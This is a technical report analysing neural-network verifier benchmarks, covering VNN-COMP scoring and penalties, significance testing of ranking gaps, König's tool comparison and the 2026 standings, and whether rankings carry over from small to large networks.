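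VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for no answer and −150 for an incorrect result. If tool $t$ has $c$ correct and $w$ incorrect results on benchmark $b$, it gets

$$p_{t,b}=10\,c-150\,w$$

points. The organizers then scale these points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, count negative totals as zero, and add up the benchmarks:

$$S_t=\sum_b 100\cdot\frac{\max(0,\;p_{t,b})}{\max_{t'}\,p_{t',b}} .$$

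Every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. Cersyve has 12 instances and safeNLP has 1,080, so when a rival tool settles every instance correctly, one Cersyve instance is worth 8.3 points and one safeNLP instance is worth 0.09. NeuralSAT settled one more Cersyve instance than PyRAT, while PyRAT settled 84 more safeNLP instances than NeuralSAT. Leaving penalties aside, NeuralSAT's one extra instance is worth more than PyRAT's 84, which add up to 7.8 points.

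Weighting by instances would also be a problem, because a third of the result would then depend on two small sentence classifiers with one hidden layer each. Equal weighting limits the influence of any one benchmark but makes the choice of benchmarks matter more. If two benchmarks use similar networks, that type of network counts twice. Brix and colleagues note that adding up benchmark scores favours tools that support all the benchmarks. They consider this a valuable incentive for developers but acknowledge that it may discourage new teams.

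Because scores are scaled to the best tool's, one tool's results can change the scores of all the others. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN had 59 correct results and one incorrect one, for 440 points, while Vibecheck had 53 correct results, for 530. Vibecheck therefore scored 100 and α,β-CROWN 83.0. Without that one error, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8.

SV-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers of ordinary computer programs, avoids this effect by dividing the points in each category by the number of tasks instead of by the best tool's points (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). The categories still have equal weight, but a rival's performance doesn't change a tool's score. A benchmark on which every tool does badly also counts for less. For example, α,β-CROWN settled 36 of 45 instances on the traffic-sign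 benchmark, so it would score 80 under this method instead of 100.

### How penalties kept NeuralSAT out of third place

NeuralSAT settled 963 of safeNLP's 1,080 instances correctly and had 86 incorrect results. Its points were

$$10\cdot 963-150\cdot 86=9{,}630-12{,}900=-3{,}270,$$

which the organizers recorded as a score of 0. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have scored $9{,}630/10{,}800$, or 89.2. Its total would have risen from 1,725.5 to about 1,814.7, just above PyRAT's 1,813.6.

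A single error would have been enough to put NeuralSAT slightly behind PyRAT, with scores of 87.8 on safeNLP and 1,813.3 overall. Its safeNLP score would have reached zero after 65 errors, so the last 21 of its 86 errors made no difference.

Third place could also depend on ACT, which finished tenth. Scores on the vision-transformer benchmark are scaled to the highest number of proofs, which is ACT's claimed 200. If the organizers withdrew those proofs, α,β-CROWN's 123 would become the maximum, and PyRAT would gain 21.9 points and NeuralSAT 19.7. PyRAT would then again lead a NeuralSAT with no safeNLP penalties, by about one point.

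### Are heavy penalties a good idea?

The main argument for them is that people use verifiers to get guarantees. NeuralSAT gave 1,049 definite answers on safeNLP, and about one in twelve was incorrect. A user who can't tell which ones are incorrect can't rely on any of them. A score that counted only correct answers would rank NeuralSAT above a tool that answered 900 instances without any errors.

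Penalties also discourage guessing. If a guess is correct with probability $q$, it gains points on average only when

$$10q-150(1-q)>0,\qquad\text{that is, } q>93.75\%.$$

With the 100-point penalty used in 2021 and 2022, the threshold was 90.9%. SV-COMP's threshold is 94.1%, because a wrong proof there loses 32 points and a correct one earns 2. A method that guesses accurately enough can still gain points despite a penalty of this size. SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers aren't proofs, had so few recorded errors that it probably gained more points than it lost by guessing.

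One objection to VNN-COMP's scoring is that it penalizes an invalid counterexample as heavily as a false proof, although a false proof is far more dangerous. SV-COMP penalizes a wrong proof twice as heavily as a false alarm. It also requires tools to supply evidence for their answers, and a correct answer gets neither points nor a penalty if no checking program confirms its evidence.

Errors are also rarely independent. A single bug can affect dozens of similar instances, so 86 penalties may reflect one mistake. The effect of an error also depends on the benchmark. A tool with 11 correct results and one incorrect one on Cersyve would have −40 points and score zero, while a tool with 1,079 correct results and one incorrect one on safeNLP would score 98.5. Because the minimum score is zero, Agate's 661 errors on safeNLP hurt its score no more than skipping the benchmark would have.

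Finally, heavy penalties make the ranking sensitive to the rule for accepting counterexamples. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the 2025 runs with a tolerance of one millionth, more counterexamples contradicted other tools' proofs, and the number of recorded errors rose from 62 to 495. NeuralSAT's errors rose from 5 to 17, and its score fell by 70 points. Similarly, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that the organizers awarded third place to two tools because their order depended partly on how incorrect results were judged.

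These objections are mostly about how the competition applies its penalties, and they don't make false proofs acceptable. A better rule would keep a heavy penalty for confirmed false proofs and count invalid counterexamples as unanswered instances. Reports could also list errors next to the score, so readers can decide how much an error should count.

### Is a gap larger than chance?

A different selection of images, networks or benchmarks would have given different results, so a small gap may not mean much. The simplest improvement is to compare two verifiers instance by instance. Instances that both solve, or both fail to solve, don't affect the difference between them. Let $b$ be the number that only the first verifier solves and $c$ the number that only the second solves. If the instances are independent and the verifiers equally good,

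$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

will usually lie between −2 and 2.

König's published counts are enough to do this calculation for the GPU tools on MNIST ReLU networks. They imply that α,β-CROWN solved 197 instances that MN-BaB did not, and MN-BaB solved 53 that α,β-CROWN did not. This gives $z=144/\sqrt{250}\approx 9.1$, so the difference seems too large to be due to chance.

However, the 2,500 instances come from only 25 networks, with 100 images each. If a verifier's bounds are too loose for one network, it may fail on most of that network's images, so the 100 images are not independent tests. Le and Cao found that training the same architecture with a different random seed can also change the results greatly.

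Suppose two verifiers run on ten networks with 100 images each. They tie on eight networks, and on each of the other two the first verifier solves 40 more images than the second. The paired test treats these as 80 independent wins and gives $z=8.9$, even though the whole lead comes from two networks.

Resampling by network takes this into account. A researcher draws ten networks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and keeps all the images of each network drawn. After calculating the difference between the verifiers, the researcher repeats the process several thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on which networks happened to be in the study. In this example, a draw misses both of the decisive networks with probability

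$$0.8^{10}\approx 0.107,$$

so the lead disappears in about 11% of the samples. Resampling individual images would almost never produce a tie. Near-copies, such as the simplified versions of the OVAL networks, should stay together as one unit when researchers resample.

The same idea applies to whole competitions, with benchmarks as the units. For α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools of 2026, the differences between their scores on the 24 benchmarks have a standard deviation of about 9.3 points. The standard error of the total gap is therefore about $9.3\times\sqrt{24}\approx 46$ points. The actual gap was 65 points, 39 of them from the traffic-sign benchmark. Without NeuralSAT's safeNLP penalties, the gap between it and PyRAT would be 1 point, with a standard error of about 63. These standard errors are only a rough guide, because voters chose the benchmarks and they are not a random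 sample. Even so, a one-point lead would be far too small to show which tool is better.

### Separate results for proofs and counterexamples

A significant difference in the total may come only from proofs or only from counterexamples. In 2021 the competition tried to correct for this by awarding 1 point instead of 10 for a counterexample when a simple attack could find one, according to Brix and colleagues. The organizers dropped this distinction in 2022. SV-COMP instead publishes two additional rankings, one for reported violations only and one for claimed proofs only.

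For VNN-COMP 2026, separate counts show differences that the totals conceal:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |

n2v found more counterexamples than NeuralSAT but fewer than half as many proofs. For someone looking for faults in a network, n2v may be a reasonable choice, but its results are much weaker for certifying robustness. Researchers can apply the paired comparison and the resampling to each column separately, because a verifier may have a clear lead in proofs and none in counterexamples.

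## How verifiers rank on small networks

König's comparison, which used verifier versions from about 2022, is still the broadest on small networks. It covers 79 classifiers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each and nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. At least 20 of the networks, including the 18 versions of the fully connected 6×500 network, exceed this report's million-parameter limit, so the results mix small and somewhat larger networks.

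The main analysis uses a radius of 0.012 and a time limit of one hour per instance. The table covers the networks that use only ReLU. There are 25 of these per dataset, which gives 2,500 instances per dataset. BaDNB builds on BaB, an early branch-and-bound verifier.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST, solved | MNIST, proofs | CIFAR-10, solved | CIFAR-10, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 2,143 | 1,828 | 61 |
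| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 2,025 | 1,639 | 16 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 1,675 | 841 | 20 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 1,686 | 76 | 26 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 1,072 | 2,332 | 86 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 995 | 400 | 6 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 748 | 915 | 20 |
| BaB | CPU | 358 | 161 | 307 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN leads on MNIST, where BaDNB is only fifth, but BaDNB leads on CIFAR-10 by about 500 instances. nnenum falls from fourth place on MNIST to last on CIFAR-10.

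### Why the order reverses

BaDNB's low MNIST count is due to errors and has little to do with its algorithm. All 1,312 instances that it left unsolved ended in errors rather than timeouts. A tool that can't read a network fails on all 100 of its instances, so BaDNB may have been unable to read as many as 13 of the 25 networks, with a dozen other errors elsewhere. Its success rate is 48% if the errors count as failures and 100% if they are excluded, but 100% is probably too generous because some of the errors may occur only on hard instances.

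The other GPU tools also failed mostly because of errors. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN had 251 errors and only 2 timeouts, and MN-BaB had 301 errors and 96 timeouts. On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN timed out 20 times, MN-BaB 31 times and BaDNB never. With an hour per instance, the ranking of the three GPU tools therefore mainly reflects how many of the networks each could process.

Software problems affected the CPU tools most on CIFAR-10. Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet each had 1,400 errors, the number expected if 14 of the 25 networks didn't work with these tools through DNNV. Of the remaining 1,100 instances, Neurify solved 83%, VeriNet 76%, Marabou 36% and nnenum 7%. nnenum ran out of memory on the 1,024 it didn't solve, probably because its star sets need a variable for every input that can change, and a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many inputs as an MNIST image. The 3 GB memory limit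 made this worse. On MNIST, a 30 GB limit mostly turned memory failures into timeouts, but König reports no such test for CIFAR-10.

The two datasets also test different abilities, since most settled MNIST instances were proved, while most settled CIFAR-10 instances had counterexamples. nnenum proved all 26 of the CIFAR-10 properties that any CPU tool proved, but it came last because it found only about 50 counterexamples, while Neurify and VeriNet found more than 800 each.

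BaDNB leads on CIFAR-10 by either measure. It proved 86 of the 102 properties that at least one GPU tool proved, compared with 61 for α,β-CROWN. This lead is weaker evidence than its lead in counterexamples, because the 86 proofs may come from just a few networks. In addition, six of the 25 networks are the OVAL networks and their simplified copies. BaDNB is part of the OVAL framework, so its developers probably made sure it worked well on those networks.

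The published counts for BaB don't add up. Its 358 solved MNIST instances include 161 proofs, which implies 197 counterexamples, but the total for all five CPU tools is only 169. Some of BaB's answers probably conflicted with another tool's proof. König seems to have counted such instances as unsat, because some verifiers don't return a checkable counterexample. The study has no penalty for incorrect answers, so a few of the solved counts may be slightly too high.

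### Other activation functions

All eight tools support ReLU, but few support other activation functions. The table shows how many instances each tool solved at a radius of 0.012. A dash means that König did not run the tool on that group.

| Networks | Instances | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | BaDNB | VeriNet | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, MNIST | 600 | 319 | 0 | – | 556 | – |
| Tanh, CIFAR-10 | 600 | 497 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
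| Sigmoid, MNIST | 600 | 306 | 305 | – | 581 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, CIFAR-10 | 600 | 538 | 338 | – | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU and max pooling, MNIST | 400 | 128 | 115 | 85 | – | 5 |
| ReLU and max pooling, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 | 64 | 0 | – | 0 |

On the MNIST networks with tanh or sigmoid, VeriNet solved over 200 more instances than α,β-CROWN in each group while using a single CPU core. It solved no instances on the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks. Limited software support is again the likely cause, since VeriNet also failed on 14 of the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks.

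α,β-CROWN needed only 1.16 seconds on average for the tanh instances it solved on MNIST, so more time would probably not have helped it with the other 281. The version in this study predates GenBaB, a 2024 extension that lets α,β-CROWN branch on functions other than ReLU. Without it, the tool may have had no way to improve a tanh bound that was too loose. These rows are therefore a poor guide to the current version.

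### How the radius changes the order

On each dataset, ranking the eight tools by their totals over all nine radii gives the same order as ranking them at radius 0.012 alone. The radius made little difference to how the tools compared on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, Marabou's position changed greatly with the radius, which the totals don't show. Most of the other CPU tools solved far more instances than Marabou at small radii, but Marabou matched or passed them at large radii.

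Marabou solved 20 MNIST instances at a radius of 0.012 that no other CPU tool solved. Over all nine radii it solved 784 such instances, an average of about 96 at each of the other eight. Nearly all of Marabou's results were proofs (9,290 of 9,457). When König counted only proofs and included the GPU tools, Marabou accounted for 61% of the MNIST properties that exactly one tool had proved. VeriNet's share was 24% with counterexamples included but rounded to zero without them, so its unique results were mostly counterexamples.

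The reason for Marabou's rise is unclear. No other tool confirmed the proofs that only Marabou found, and the study had no known answers to check them against. Running a current verifier on a few hundred of those cases would show whether Marabou is strong at large radii or sometimes returns "unsat" incorrectly.

A further MNIST test compared only nnenum and VeriNet, at a radius of 0.2. The two were almost level at 0.012, but at 0.2 the published failure counts imply that VeriNet solved 1,434 of the 2,500 instances and nnenum 595. VeriNet's dedicated search for counterexamples probably explains much of the gap, since more images have counterexamples at such a large radius.

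### How much a second verifier adds

König and colleagues conclude that no single verifier is best on all instances and that the tools complement each other. The first conclusion is clearly true, since different tools lead on the two datasets. Within a single dataset, though, the best tool of each hardware type did almost as well as all of them combined.

| ReLU networks, radius 0.012 | Best single tool | All tools of that type | Best tool's share |
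|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, MNIST | 1,799 (VeriNet) | 1,913 | 94% |
| CPU, CIFAR-10 | 915 (Neurify) | 972 | 94% |
| GPU, MNIST | 2,247 (α,β-CROWN) | 2,308 | 97% |
| GPU, CIFAR-10 | 2,332 (BaDNB) | 2,364 | 99% |

König also calculated what would happen if two CPU tools shared the hour, with 1,800 seconds each. VeriNet and nnenum would solve 1,817 MNIST instances, 18 more than VeriNet alone. Neurify and VeriNet would solve 963 on CIFAR-10, 48 more than Neurify alone. These gains require no extra computing time, but they are small. Choosing the right tool for the type of network matters much more. A user who picked α,β-CROWN for CIFAR-10 because it had won on MNIST would solve about 500 fewer instances than with the best tool.

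### The 2022 competition had a clearer winner

König applied the same analysis to the results of VNN-COMP 2022, where developers had adapted their tools to the benchmarks. Three of the tools in the analysis, including a version of VeriNet, ran on GPUs. The table shows how many instances each solved.

| Type of network | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet | Solved only by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
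| Fully connected | 448 | 433 | 435 | 11 |
| Convolutional and residual | 312 | 254 | 259 | 28 |
| Complex | 191 | 125 | 60 | 66 |

Of the three GPU verifiers, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, only α,β-CROWN solved instances that the other two missed, though its lead was only 3% on fully connected networks, the group closest to the small networks considered here. Marabou, a CPU tool, solved only 122 convolutional and residual instances, but it was the only tool to solve 36 of them.

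The GPU tools complemented each other in one study but not in the other. König thinks the most likely reason is the size and diversity of the test set, 79 networks compared with 17. The competition's count understates its variety, because it includes only the networks for image robustness. The reanalysed data had other problems. For example, FastBATLLNN solved 32 instances in the fully connected group, although it handles only two-level lattice networks.

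Two other differences probably matter more. BaDNB didn't enter the 2022 competition, and it accounted for 250 of the 277 CIFAR-10 instances that only one GPU tool solved in König's study.

The second difference is software support. On CIFAR-10, the other GPU tools solved 536 instances that α,β-CROWN did not. α,β-CROWN timed out only 20 times, so at least 516 of those failures had another cause, almost always an error. On MNIST, at least 59 of 61 such failures were not timeouts. Developers who see the benchmark networks before a competition can fix these errors, and the other tools would then solve few instances that α,β-CROWN did not. Faster settings alone would have changed much less, because so few of its runs reached the time limit.

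Diversity still matters, since each additional source of networks may include one that a tool can't read. The algorithms themselves also seem to differ. BaDNB solved 8 MNIST instances at radius 0.012 that no other GPU tool solved. Over all nine radii there were 287 such instances, but the error counts for the other radii are not published. König and colleagues have released their experimental data, so anyone could repeat the ranking on only the networks that all three GPU tools can process. If α,β-CROWN dominated there too, software support would be the main explanation.

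### The 2026 standings

α,β-CROWN was still in first place four years later. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, where the highest possible score was 2,400 and there were 3,373 instances:

| Place | Verifier | Score | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
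| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 |

The first three tools finished in the same order in the extended track. Scores drop sharply after second place, partly because some tools entered fewer benchmarks. Bright entered only 11, with an average score of 91. On those 11, Bright scored a total of 1,000.5, slightly more than PyRAT (995.4) and NeuralSAT (948.0).

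### Vibecheck's second place

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They entered it in every benchmark, and it had no recorded errors. Wehbe and Bak also work on nnenum, which finished eleventh with 58 errors and solved fewer than half as many instances as Vibecheck.

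This is strong evidence that an AI coding agent can help experts build a competitive verifier very quickly, but not that someone without their experience could do the same. Bak had written nnenum and had helped run the competition since at least 2021, so he knew the methods and the benchmarks well.

It is also hard to tell how much of the result comes from new ideas. Most of Vibecheck's components, such as zonotopes, star sets and optimized slopes, are established techniques, and its developers describe only the GPU branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". Running Vibecheck with a standard branch-and-bound method instead would show how much that solver adds.

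Vibecheck's error-free record is weak evidence that it is sound, as it would be for any verifier, but the record includes the two most relevant benchmarks, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench.

### Where the tools tie on small networks

Four of the 2026 benchmarks consist almost entirely of small networks. The table shows the number of settled instances on each, and the total number of proofs. It leaves out Agate, because of its bug, and SobolBox, whose "unsat" answers aren't proofs.

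| Verifier | ACAS Xu (186) | CORA (180) | SAT ReLU (100) | ReluSplitter (120) | Proofs on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 152 | 100 | 120 | 310 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 152 | 100 | 120 | 310 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 151 | 100 | 108 | 297 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 150 | 89 | 94 | 272 |
| Bright | 179 | 149 | 100 | 82 | 264 |
| ACT | 178 | 6 | 51 | 108 | 225 |
| CORA | 184 | 140 | 99 | Not entered | 208 |
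| NNV | 177 | 104 | 50 | 57 | 181 |
| nnenum | 183 | 22 | 31 | 0 | 163 |
| SuperSimple | 92 | 147 | 65 | 52 | 134 |
| n2v | 118 | 145 | 50 | 33 | 108 |

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck have identical counts on all four, for proofs as well as counterexamples. They also both settled all 1,080 instances of safeNLP and all 62 of Collins-RUL-CNN, a set of small convolutional networks that predict how long aircraft parts will last. Across these six benchmarks, each tool left only 28 of 1,728 instances undecided, all of them in CORA. On MalBeWare, where some of the networks are slightly larger, α,β-CROWN settled two more instances, worth 1.3 points. Almost all of its 65-point lead therefore comes from benchmarks with larger or less conventional networks.

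Below the top two, the order depends on the benchmark. On ACAS Xu, nine tools settled at least 95% of the instances. On the CORA benchmark, the top seven tools are within seven instances of each other. The CORA verifier ranked only eighth on this benchmark, which its developers had proposed, so knowing the networks in advance doesn't guarantee a good result.

ReluSplitter separates the next group much better. In Li and Nguyen's experiments, NeuralSAT was the only one of four verifiers without a timeout on the destabilized networks. In the competition, it left 12 instances undecided, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the instances and time limits were different and α,β-CROWN's developers could choose settings for the benchmark. But it suggests that NeuralSAT's advantage was specific to Li and Nguyen's setup. The 12 instances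 NeuralSAT missed were all proofs, as were the 26 that PyRAT missed and the 38 that Bright missed.

On SAT ReLU, the tools differ mainly in how they handle large numbers of cases. Every tool in the table except nnenum, SuperSimple and CORA found all 50 counterexamples, and CORA missed one. Proofs were much harder for the tools based on star sets. Of the 50 true properties, nnenum proved three, and NNV and n2v proved none. PyRAT proved 39.

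SuperSimple's 31 proofs on this benchmark look suspicious, because it never splits a problem. Take the encoding of SAT ReLU given earlier and set every variable to 0.5. Each clause then adds up to 1.5, so the first output is 1, as a counterexample requires. Each variable contributes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0)=0.5$$

to the second output, which rules this input out in the real network. But the triangle around the second ReLU allows it to be as high as 0.25 at that point, and the contribution can then fall to $0.5-2\cdot0.25=0$. Both conditions for a counterexample are satisfied, whatever the formula is. Linear bounds without splitting therefore can't prove any of these properties in exact arithmetic.

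If the benchmark uses this encoding, SuperSimple's proofs must depend on rounding, which makes a bound slightly positive when it should be exactly zero. The same effect would produce false proofs for formulas that have a solution, which may explain the tool's 14 errors on this benchmark. The competition credited the 31 answers because they happened to be correct.

The competition gives no points for speed, but running times can differ widely even among tools that settle the same instances. On the first 45 ACAS Xu instances, in all of which the property holds, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per instance, Vibecheck between 3.3 and 5.4, and NeuralSAT between 11 and 31. nnenum was the fastest tool on the first instance, at about one second, but took 77.5 seconds on another. For someone with thousands of similar properties to check, these differences matter more than the three instances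 that kept NeuralSAT and nnenum from a perfect result.

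## Whether the ranking holds on larger networks

Anyone who picks a verifier based on results from small networks assumes that the ranking stays the same as networks grow. In an early test of this assumption, Li and colleagues trained seven CIFAR-10 architectures, three fully connected and four convolutional, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons. They trained one version of each architecture on adversarial examples and another with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method based on CROWN and interval bounds. They then ran each verification method on 100 images at a radius of 8/255, with a limit of 60 seconds per image.

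The table shows the percentage of images that four of the methods proved robust. "B&B" is the branch-and-bound verifier. Interval bounds have no column under adversarial training because they proved no images robust on any of those networks.

| Network | Adversarial: MIP | B&B | CROWN | Certified: MIP | B&B | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A (50 neurons) | 19 | 19 | 15 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
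| Fully connected B | 1 | 7 | 6 | 25 | 23 | 20 | 25 |
| Fully connected C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 30 |
| Convolutional A | 0 | 8 | 8 | 34 | 34 | 33 | 34 |
| Convolutional B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Convolutional C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 38 |
| Convolutional D (about 200,000) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The exact methods were best on the smallest network. With adversarial training, the MIP solver proved only one image in 100 robust on the next network. With certified training, it still narrowly led on convolutional network B, but it proved no images robust on C or D. On several of the larger networks, branch and bound proved the same number of images robust as CROWN or one more, so splitting seems to have added little within 60 seconds.

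Li and colleagues concluded that complete verifiers are the best choice on relatively small models and that linear relaxations usually lead on larger ones. The ranking did change with network size, but it depended at least as much on training. On the same architecture, convolutional network C, interval bounds proved 38% of images robust after certified training and none after adversarial training. The methods can't be ranked on the adversarially trained versions of the larger networks because almost all of them scored zero, which can mean that a method's bounds were too loose or that it ran out of time.

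These results are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison doesn't include β-CROWN or any of the other GPU branch-and-bound tools that lead today.

### The same tools on small and large networks in 2026

The 2026 competition ran many of the same tools on both small and larger networks. The table gives the percentage of instances each tool settled, calculated from Ladner and colleagues' results. ACAS Xu and CORA are the small-network benchmarks. A dash means the tool did not enter. An asterisk means it entered but has no row in the results, which the organizers say happens when a tool times out on every instance.

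| Verifier | ACAS Xu | CORA | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Challenging Certified Training | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 63.3 | 100 |
| Vibecheck | 100 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 55.0 | 88.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 98.4 | 83.9 | 68.5 | 68.0 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Bright | 96.2 | 82.8 | 61.0 | 70.0 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 100 | 83.3 | 59.5 | 55.0 | 26.7 | 83.3 |
| NNV | 95.2 | 57.8 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 0* |
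| ACT | 95.7 | 3.3 | 24.5 | 0* | 0* | 0* |
| SuperSimple | 49.5 | 81.7 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 0* |
| n2v | 63.4 | 80.6 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 6.7 | 0* |
| CORA | 98.9 | 77.8 | 0* | 0* | 0* | – |

The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for ACAS Xu. Nine tools have results on both. One way to compare the two orders is to take every pair of tools and check whether the same one is ahead on both benchmarks. Nine tools form 36 pairs. Of these, 29 agree and four disagree:

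- PyRAT beats NeuralSAT and Bright on ACAS Xu but loses to both on CIFAR-100.
- ACT beats NNV on ACAS Xu but not on CIFAR-100.
- n2v beats SuperSimple on ACAS Xu but not on CIFAR-100.

The other three pairs are ties among α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, which all settled every ACAS Xu instance.

Kendall's tau-b turns these counts into a single number. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. With $C$ pairs that agree, $D$ that disagree, $N$ pairs in total, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ pairs tied on each benchmark,

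$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}=\frac{29-4}{\sqrt{(36-3)(36-0)}}\approx 0.73 .$$

This is a fairly strong correlation, but it depends heavily on which tools are included. The CORA verifier settled 98.9% of ACAS Xu and entered CIFAR-100, where it has no row. If its result counts as zero, there are 45 pairs, of which 32 agree and 10 disagree, and

$$\tau_b=\frac{32-10}{\sqrt{42\cdot 45}}\approx 0.51 .$$

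nnenum settled as many ACAS Xu instances as NeuralSAT but did not enter CIFAR-100. Counting it as zero too would lower the value to 0.38. That is harsh, since nobody knows how it would have done, but tools that skip a benchmark are often the ones least suited to it. Leaving them out makes the ranking look more stable than it is.

The correlation also comes mostly from comparisons between strong and weak tools. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright and PyRAT all beat the other four tools on both benchmarks, which accounts for 20 of the 29 agreeing pairs. Among the five leaders, five pairs agree, two disagree and three tie, for a tau-b of only 0.36. ACAS Xu is therefore useful for telling strong tools from weak ones, but not very useful for predicting which strong tool will be best on a larger image classifier.

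Other benchmarks can be compared with CIFAR-100 in the same way:

| Benchmark compared with CIFAR-100 | Tools | Agree | Disagree | Tied | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9 | 29 | 4 | 3 | 0.73 |
| CORA | 9 | 30 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| ReluSplitter | 9 | 30 | 4 | 2 | 0.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 25 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |

TinyImageNet has the highest value, but it has a lot in common with CIFAR-100. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks, with similar residual networks and the same kind of filter. The two disagreements are between neighbours in the ranking. Vibecheck beat α,β-CROWN by one instance on TinyImageNet, and Bright beat NeuralSAT by four.

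A rank correlation does not measure the size of the gaps between tools, which changed much more than their order. The same five tools lead on the CORA benchmark and on CIFAR-100. On CORA they are within 1.7 percentage points of each other, or three instances out of 180. The range is 20.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 34 on TinyImageNet. A user who saw only the CORA results might choose PyRAT over α,β-CROWN for its speed or licence and expect it to settle almost as many instances. On TinyImageNet, PyRAT settled 67 fewer out of 200.

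Some of NNV's 93 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet may be probabilistic. Its developers say its probabilistic method scales better to large networks, and the published counts don't separate that method's answers from deterministic proofs. NNV's running times are weak evidence that it was running a search rather than drawing a fixed number of samples. It took 34.5 seconds on an instance that PyRAT settled in 3.6, and 61.2 seconds on one that took PyRAT 64.1. Leaving NNV out changes the correlation between ACAS Xu and CIFAR-100 only from 0.73 to 0.72.

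### Size alone does not set the difficulty

It would be natural to conclude that larger networks are harder and therefore separate the tools better. The results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, don't support such a simple rule:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
| CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 84.4% |
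| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 100% |

The smallest networks in the table have the lowest share, and the largest have the highest. VGG-16 is an image classifier with about 36 times as many parameters as the larger CIFAR-100 network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable. The time limit was also longer, averaging 20 minutes per instance compared with 100 seconds on CIFAR-100.

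Five tools, ACT, NNV, nnenum, n2v and SuperSimple, entered the VGG-16 benchmark and settled no instances, while four others settled between 15 and 18 each. Network size does matter here, because a benchmark with a very large network and small perturbations seems to test mainly whether a tool can process the network at all.

MetaRoom's convolutional networks, which are more moderate in size, show a similar pattern. They classify objects in rooms as a camera moves by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Eight tools settled at least 90% of the instances, so these networks distinguish the leading tools hardly better than CORA's do, although some are several times larger.

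Small networks can also separate the leading tools. On ReluSplitter, whose networks have at most 625,000 parameters, the five leaders range from 68.3% to 100%, a wider spread than on CIFAR-100. Their order is the same as on CIFAR-100 except that Bright and PyRAT are swapped. Small networks therefore don't necessarily produce a near-tie like the one on CORA, where nearly every instance is either easy or too hard for all the tools.

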